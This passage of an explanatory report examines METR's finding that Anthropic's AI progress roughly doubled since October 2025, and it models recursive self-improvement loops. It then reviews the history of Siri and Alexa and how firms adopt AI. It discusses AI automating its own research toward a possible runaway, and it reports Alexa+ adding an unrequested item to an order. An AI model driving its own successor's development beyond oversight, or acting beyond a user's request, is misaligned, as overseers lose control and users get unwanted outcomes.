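METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

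METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

Three unreleased internal models were important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the interpretation that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, because progress after Mythos was also faster than before. He writes that one could argue for that interpretation with only the public models.

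METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Anthropic's use of computing power was still growing, but at the same rate as before or more slowly. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from growth in computing power and half from better methods. If the first half continued at its old pace and total progress became 1.9 times as fast, progress from better methods must have become 2.8 times as fast.

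METR also considered the limits of algorithms, training computation, experimental computation and data, and found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next twelve months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered the right limits.

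Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This is consistent with the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering but failed when they had to judge their results. A company whose researchers supply that judgement could speed up a great deal before agents can work without them.

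### How reliable the estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one method. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices, according to Bot Mutiny. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low. For example, suppose leading companies normally gained 12 points a year, but Anthropic gained only 9 a year before October 2025 and 17 a year afterward. Its new pace would be 1.9 times its earlier pace, but only 1.4 times the normal one. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually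 slow.

The index also consists of tasks whose results are easy to check. Agents are best at research that can be scored automatically, so their help should improve performance on such tasks first. Progress on less clearly defined work might have sped up less, or not at all. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR recognises its index could exaggerate the real improvement for this reason.

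*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, also lists reasons why METR may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's staff initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on computing power, but they changed their minds.

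The redactions are a more serious problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that this removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts who saw the data could disagree.

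McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions also meant that Anthropic, the company METR was assessing, decided which evidence the public could see. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, in what NDTV called potentially the biggest offering ever, and investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

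The estimate could still be right despite the redactions. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions, even though they cast doubt on the company's earlier assurance that AI had not yet doubled its pace. The published figures alone are good evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster on benchmarks, but weaker evidence of how much faster.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

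METR could not have half of Anthropic work without AI for a year, which would have directly tested whether AI sped up progress. Instead, it had to rule out other causes and check whether the remaining evidence was consistent with a large effect from AI. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long.

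This is reasonable but not conclusive. The 2024 speed-up lasted more than a year, and AI assistance probably had little to do with it. One breakthrough can take a long time to exploit fully, and several separate improvements could keep progress fast for twelve months. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its case for AI is therefore stronger for the later part of the year, when Anthropic's staff had more capable models.

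In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the pace of progress rises with labour to the power 0.55, so the two kinds of estimate differ widely. If everyone's labour really were worth 12 times as much, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast. AI would need to make researchers only about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

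In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold gain as AI being as useful as having each employee do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. According to the post's title, confirmation of that gain would "radically shorten" the author's forecasts.

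METR's assessment does not confirm that figure for the spring, but by October the pace had risen more than many specialists expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The top of his range meets the bottom of METR's, so both could be right if most of METR's uncertainties resolved toward the low end. By METR's central estimates, his forecast was too low, even counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

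### What Anthropic itself has estimated

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether progress is 1.8 or 2.1 times as fast therefore has practical consequences, although no current method can measure the pace that precisely.

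In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company was below its thresholds. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

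In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer showed increases in ability.

The confidential version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just below two, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the company did "exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

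The later estimates rose quickly:

| Estimate | When | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version | August 2026 | Significant, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, confidential version | August 2026 | Just below 2 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | About 1.7 times |
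| METR, with newer unreleased models | November 2026 | 1.9 times |

METR had more information about the same period because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore does not mean that progress sped up by that much between the two publications.

The estimates also measure different things. The risk report compared Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares the recent pace with an earlier one, whatever caused the difference. On METR's central figures, the total pace has roughly doubled, but AI has made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Whether Anthropic has reached a threshold of two could therefore depend on which comparison is used. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks from her reading of the policy that the company has already crossed it.

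McCandlish wrote on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. On November 24, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch story headlined "Anthropic warns that it's very close to RSI capability" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The Indian Express uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. The warning probably uses this strict definition, because Anthropic would already have reached RSI under looser definitions that include AI that only assists researchers. It is a forecast about that ability and doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up research now.

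### Evidence from other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the best evidence from elsewhere is less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that influential forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can score. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening.

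Naam is right that agents are much less capable in OpenAI's research than on METR's tests, but they may not be improving much more slowly. The success rates OpenAI reported for March and October imply that the 50 percent time horizon for its internal tasks doubled roughly every five months, compared with about four months on METR's recent trend. These are rough estimates from two dates, and Naam's comparison uses a stricter success rate and a shorter period. Even so, agents could be improving quickly while still far behind the forecasts.

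Naam's evidence also doesn't contradict METR's main finding, which is limited to well-specified tasks. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace could have doubled while OpenAI's changed less, or both companies could be improving much faster on benchmarks than in their daily work.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. Measured at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's daily use rose by 62 percent between September and October, and use at the 90th percentile doubled to $23,000 a day. But these figures measure how much computing the agents use, and a researcher who runs ten times as many agents does not necessarily make ten times as much progress.

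Another way to look for acceleration is to count discoveries. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR note from August 2026, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and research on algorithms. Such counts avoid the problem that developers may tune their models to benchmarks, but they also depend on how many people are searching and how many easy discoveries are left. An earlier METR note examined the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and separated people's contributions from those of AI agents. Records like these can show what AI contributed to each improvement, which an index can't, but the largest companies don't publish them for their most important research.

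### Why twice as fast is not yet a runaway loop

A runaway would appear on the index as a line that keeps getting steeper. But a loop too weak to run away can still permanently double the pace of progress. Suppose that new chips and staff would raise AI capability by 1 percent on their own. If the loop strength is 0.5, the first pass through the loop adds another 0.5 percent, the next adds 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent including the original 1 percent. As long as the company keeps adding chips and staff at the same rate, progress will settle at twice the pace it would have had without the loop.

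| Loop strength | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast and the pace has settled, the loop strength is about 0.4, somewhat below the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. But if the loop strength were above one, the pace would also double at some point as it kept rising. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the pace has settled or is still rising.

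In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three questions: how much research labour a better model supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is fixed, and how much further progress the extra effort brings.

Davidson changed his mind most about the first step, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have made AI much more useful to researchers. He changed it only slightly about the second step. A doubled pace contradicts some economists' view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent a large speed-up from the start. It does not rule out a shortage that begins to matter later, which he always considered more plausible. It also doesn't settle whether much of the progress in algorithms depends on training ever larger models.

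On the last step, he thinks some of the recent progress came from new opportunities, such as reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Sceptics who doubt that AI supplied the extra labour have to explain the faster progress in some other way. The obvious alternative is that research effort now brings a higher return than they thought, which would also strengthen the loop once AI does more of the research.

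Davidson concludes the assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. His extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, which is the point in dispute.

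A second doubling would be much stronger evidence. If Anthropic's progress became four times as fast as before October 2025, a slow baseline could no longer explain the change, because the second doubling would be relative to the fast year that METR has already measured. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also seem less likely to stop the loop soon. If the pace settled at that level and AI caused the whole increase, the loop strength would be about 0.75, still too low for a runaway.

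The cause and timing of a speedup would therefore matter as much as its size. If Anthropic had bought chips or hired researchers much faster, a second doubling would be little evidence of self-improvement. If those inputs kept growing at their old rates and the second doubling took only six months, after a first that took about a year, the pattern would fit the claim of runaway self-improvement. A third doubling in three months would be stronger evidence.

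This could be hard to measure. In November, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An index can register another doubling only if someone has built tests that the next models will fail, and tests of work that takes people weeks or months are slow and expensive to build. If models improve faster than researchers can write harder tests, the index could flatten while progress is still speeding up.

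## The record of voice assistants

Siri and Alexa were the first AI systems many people talked to, and both improved slowly for about ten years. People who had to keep repeating their requests may well doubt that machines are about to redesign themselves. How relevant that experience is to self-improvement depends on how the assistants worked.

### From sound to a fixed command

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa with its Echo speaker in November 2014. They differed in detail, but both handled a request in roughly these stages:

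1. A small program on the device listened for a wake word, such as "Alexa". When it detected one, the device began sending sound to the company's servers. (The first Siri had no wake word, so users held down a button instead.)
2. Speech recognition software turned the sound into text.
3. Another program matched the text to an intent, one of a fixed list of things the assistant could do, such as setting a timer. It also picked out the details that the intent required, such as the length of the timer.
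4. Code that a developer had written for that intent carried out the command and completed a prepared sentence, such as "Ten minutes, starting now."
5. Speech software read the sentence aloud.

This works well for short, common requests. But suppose someone says, "Turn off the kitchen lights and wake me half an hour earlier than usual." Even if the speech software gets every word right, the third stage must choose one intent. If it chooses the lights, they go off but the alarm doesn't change. If it chooses the alarm, the lights stay on, and the assistant still needs an exact time. It would have to look up the user's usual alarm and subtract thirty minutes, which it could do only if a developer had planned for that request.

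Developers could patch some of these failures. Splitting requests at the word "and" would separate the lights from the alarm, but it would also break "turn off the kitchen and hall lights". In 2018, Google updated its assistant to handle two commands in one sentence. Longer combinations soon become too numerous to handle one by one, however, because an assistant with 100 intents has 10,000 possible ordered pairs and a million possible sequences of three.

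Amazon let outside companies extend Alexa with "skills", which are essentially apps. For each skill, a developer listed the intents, some sample sentences and the details to extract. Alexa now has more than 100,000 skills, according to SlashGear's *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices*. Each skill added commands without improving Alexa's general handling of language. A skill for ordering pizza did not help Alexa interpret "usual" in a request about alarms, and users often had to remember a skill's name to use it.

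### What people used them for

Apple presented Siri in 2011 as an assistant that could carry out requests spoken in ordinary language. Amazon promised a useful voice assistant that would also run the connected home, according to Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review*. Most people ended up using Alexa for timers, reminders, music and the occasional weather report. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* describes how one user lost interest in Siri. He used it so much in 2011 that his family called it his girlfriend, but he almost stopped when the novelty wore off. He tried it again whenever Apple announced new features, and got bored each time.

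In some years, 15 to 25 percent of new Alexa users were no longer active in their second week, according to internal Amazon documents that Bloomberg reported on in December 2021.

Amazon earned very little from such use. It had sold many of its speakers at or below cost in the hope that people would shop by voice, but few did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure includes other products, such as Kindle readers, so it overstates what Alexa alone lost. SlashGear cites Amazon's count of more than 600 million Alexa devices, so the company had no trouble getting the technology into homes, but people found few uses for it.

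### Katz's objection

Knight (2019), in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*, interviewed Boris Katz of MIT, who built a system in the 1980s that answered questions in ordinary English. Katz was proud to have helped create something everyone now had in their pocket, but he called voice assistants "so incredibly stupid".

Katz illustrated the problem with the example of a robot that helps someone pack. If the person says that a book won't fit in the red box because it is too small, "it" means the box. If the person says "too big" instead, "it" means the book. People make the distinction without noticing because they know how books and boxes behave, and Katz thought machines lacked that knowledge. He argued that machine learning mostly captured regularities in what people say and doubted that it would lead to real understanding. He was impressed by OpenAI's newest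 language model, which had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages, but he was not sure what researchers could learn from it, noting that babies are not taught to talk by being given an encyclopedia.

Katz was right about the assistants of 2019, which had no stage that could resolve such a sentence. His example resembles those in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a standard test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to and random guessing gets half the answers right. Within about a year of the interview, the best language models scored around 90 percent after training on more text, rather than learning as a child does. Katz could still argue that the models lack real understanding, which a test score can't settle. But the method he doubted worked for interpreting such sentences, which is all a user needs to have the right lights turned off.

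### Kurzweil on talking computers

Kurzweil founded a speech recognition company in 1982, so his forecasts about talking computers concern a field he knew firsthand. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains several of them, with dates.

| Year | Kurzweil's forecast in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | People create most text by dictation | People typed it |
| 2009 | Spoken interfaces are everywhere and handle routine transactions, but are limited to particular tasks | Roughly true of Siri and Alexa, which came two and five years later, though few people bought things through them |
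| 2019 | Keyboards are rare, and most interaction with computers is by gesture and two-way speech | Touchscreens spread, but people typed on them, and speech was mostly for short commands |
| 2029 | A machine passes a rigorous test of conversation | Undecided |

The forecasts about technology were more accurate than those about habits. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its software transcribed recorded telephone conversations with errors in 5.9 percent of words, about the same as professional transcribers. Software could therefore transcribe speech well enough for dictation several years after Kurzweil's date, but people went on typing. Typing is private, does not disturb others and is easier to correct, and better speech recognition does not remove those advantages.

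Machine conversation took longer to develop than speech recognition, but then improved quickly. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people exchanged messages with a human and a machine for five minutes and then judged which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a harder test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. No one has run that test with the models of 2026. Kurzweil's predicted date for machine conversation looks much more plausible than it did in 2019, when Alexa was the obvious example of a talking machine.

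### What a language model changes

A language model replaces the fixed matching in the third stage, so developers don't have to foresee each combination of actions a user might request. The model receives the request and a description of the tools it may use, such as one that switches lights and one that reads or sets alarms. For the request about the kitchen and the alarm, it can write one instruction to turn off the lights and another to look up the usual alarm. Ordinary software runs both and returns the alarm time, say seven o'clock. The model then writes an instruction to set an alarm for half past six and composes a reply.

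According to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, Alexa+, Amazon's new version of Alexa, combines language models from Amazon and Anthropic with groups of systems and instructions for particular kinds of task, which Amazon calls "experts". Apple's new Siri sends each request to one of several models, some on the phone and some on servers, without showing the user which one. It also builds an index of the user's messages, emails, notes and calendar to answer questions about them.

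Voice assistants built on language models are far more flexible than the older ones, but harder to make dependable. In the older design, the same text led to the same piece of code every time. A language model given the same text twice can write a correct instruction the first time and a slightly different, wrong one the second. If a household gives 20 commands a day and 98 percent of them succeed, one fails every two and a half days on average. At 99.9 percent, one fails every 50 days. If a request needs five instructions and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, the request fails about one time in ten.

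Language models are weakest on reliability, as METR's curve for GPT-5 suggests. A chatbot's user can ignore a poor answer and ask again, but an assistant that unlocks the wrong door or orders the wrong dinner has already done the damage. Large models are also slower than the old matching software, and a delay of several seconds is annoying when someone only wants to turn on a light. Amazon also had to connect the models to devices and services that other companies had built for fixed commands.

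### Two slow launches

Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could use personal information about the user in June 2024, then postponed it in March 2025. According to Bloomberg's account of a staff meeting that month, the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. Apple had tried to keep the old command system and add a separate one based on language models. Its head of software, Craig Federighi, later told staff that this hybrid could not reach the quality they wanted, so they rebuilt the whole assistant.

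In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models, according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026). Apple unveiled the Gemini-powered Siri on June 8 and released it in September. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* (2026) reports that the delay had by then cost Apple $250 million in payments to customers who had bought iPhones for the promised Siri.

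Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a language model in September 2023, announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and began a full launch in the United States in February 2026. Going from demonstration to general release took 29 months, compared with 27 for Siri.

The best language models improved greatly in the meantime, so part of the delay may have been spent waiting for models good enough to do the job. But people were already holding long conversations with chatbots when Apple made its promise, so the models' conversational limits can't have been the main obstacle.

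### What they can do in late 2026

Both assistants now handle requests like the one about the lights and the alarm, at least some of the time. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises a reviewer's year with Alexa+, in which a single sentence could lock a door, turn off the lights, lower the thermostat and start a robot vacuum cleaner. The assistant also treated "I'm cold" as a request about the heating. Replies to general questions and timer requests took 3 to 5 seconds, down from 10 to 15 in her first tests in 2025. To get this far, she had to spend months deleting her old routines and duplicate devices and rebuilding her smart home from scratch.

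Alexa+ did much worse at errands. It offered to remind her about a match that had already started and added an item she had not asked for to a food order. When she tried to book an electrician, it spent ten minutes on the request and then told her to phone. It could not reliably make coffee with a supposedly compatible machine. At one point it forgot who she was, even after ten years with Alexa in her home.

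Other users disagree about whether even the basics have improved. The *Mint* reviewer found in November that follow-up questions worked reliably, that Alexa+ switched easily between English and Hindi, and that both his nine-year-old son and his 70-year-old mother could use it. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), published the same month, the reviewer went back to the old Alexa after a week because simple commands for the lights had become slow and unreliable, though some readers reported no such trouble. The old Alexa could also be unreliable. One user quoted by SlashGear had a command for dimming a light that worked for a long time, stopped, and then started working again at random.

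Apple seems to have done better at keeping simple commands working. Financial Express' *I tried the new Siri AI on my iPhone and MacBook* (2026) found that alarms, reminders and settings still worked instantly, because the phone handles them without contacting a server. Siri can also follow a conversation now. In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, the tester switched on a 7:30 alarm and asked what others he had around that time. When he then told Siri to turn "those" on as well, it turned on the right two alarms.

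Siri was less good at searching records of past activity. When the Techlicious tester asked when a contact had last phoned, Siri found no record of a call, though there had been several in recent weeks. It also missed completed reminders. *SlashGear*'s tester got Siri to find his Japanese homework in a conversation with his tutor and to work out from his photos when he had bought a keyboard, but he also reported plenty of misfires. Both tests used unfinished versions from the summer, so Apple may have fixed some of these faults.

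Viticci (2026) reviewed the finished software in *iOS and iPadOS 27* and judged Siri's models to be well behind those of the leading AI companies. He would not use them instead of ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. Siri's advantage is that it is built into the phone, so it can read the user's data and operate the apps.

Reviews like these show how voice assistants fail but not how often, because reviewers choose their own requests and tend to write about surprising results. An independent test of a few hundred ordinary household commands, repeated over several weeks, would be more informative than another dozen reviews.

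### Tunstall-Pedoe's verdict

In August 2026, a month after Altman said that the singularity had begun, Business Insider reported that William Tunstall-Pedoe thinks current AI cannot drive one. Shead reports in *William Tunstall-Pedoe* that Tunstall-Pedoe sold his voice assistant company, Evi, to Amazon in 2012 for around $26 million. According to his website, he was afterwards a key member of the team that built and launched Alexa, and he left Amazon in 2016.

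He also has money at stake. He now runs Unlikely AI, which is developing an alternative to relying on large neural networks alone and would benefit if those networks were a dead end. Turner (2022) reported in *One of the chief brains behind Amazon Alexa* that he had raised $20 million for the company by September 2022. Altman has a far larger commercial interest in the opposite outcome. These interests do not make either man's claims false, but they are a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's authority.

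Alexa's history provides little evidence about whether machines can improve themselves, because the old assistant could not write its own code, design an experiment or train a successor. Setting a timer for someone did not help Amazon's engineers build a better Alexa. Its slow progress therefore reflects how fast people could write intents and skills by hand, rather than a failure of self-improvement.

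The closest thing to an exception was a system that Amazon researchers described in 2020. People who get a wrong response often rephrase the request. The software searched for these rephrasings and learned to replace the failed wording with the one that worked, without anyone labelling the examples. In Amazon's tests, this reduced errors by more than 30 percent on the requests it rewrote. The system did improve automatically, but it could only redirect people to commands that Alexa already had, and it had little room to improve further once it had found the common rephrasings.

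Tunstall-Pedoe could still be right for other reasons. The new assistants run on the same general type of language model that AI companies use for research, and their failures resemble some of those in the shadow evaluations, where agents lost track of their plans or stopped too early. A sceptic may doubt that agents that can't be trusted to remember a household could manage a research programme that lasts for months. The comparison has some force, but Siri's models are far from the best available, and an assistant has to answer within seconds at very low cost. An AI company can let an agent work for days, run ten copies, and keep only one of the results.

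This difference also explains why AI companies can use a model long before it is dependable enough for a home voice assistant. A programmer can reject a bad answer, and tests catch many of the mistakes. Within 15 months of Claude Code's release, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code. Over nearly the same period, Amazon was still working to get Alexa+ to customers after announcing it. The long delays for assistants are therefore weak evidence that the self-improvement loop inside AI companies will be slow, but better evidence about whether the results will spread quickly through the rest of the world, which the runaway claim also requires.

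### How quickly firms adopt AI

Two products are too few to measure that spread, but the US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks about whether they use AI. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, 3.7 percent said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By August 2025 the share was 9.7 percent.

The bureau then widened the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts. The reported share jumped because of the new wording, not because adoption rose. Under that wording, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. METR's time horizons would have doubled twice in that period on the recent trend.

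If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031. Adoption may still speed up, since new technologies often spread along an S-curve. The survey may understate AI's influence because it gives a five-person shop the same weight as a company with thousands of staff, and large companies have adopted AI sooner. But it may also overstate that influence, because a firm can answer yes if it uses a chatbot to draft an occasional advertisement. More than three years after the release of GPT-4, four in five firms still answered no.
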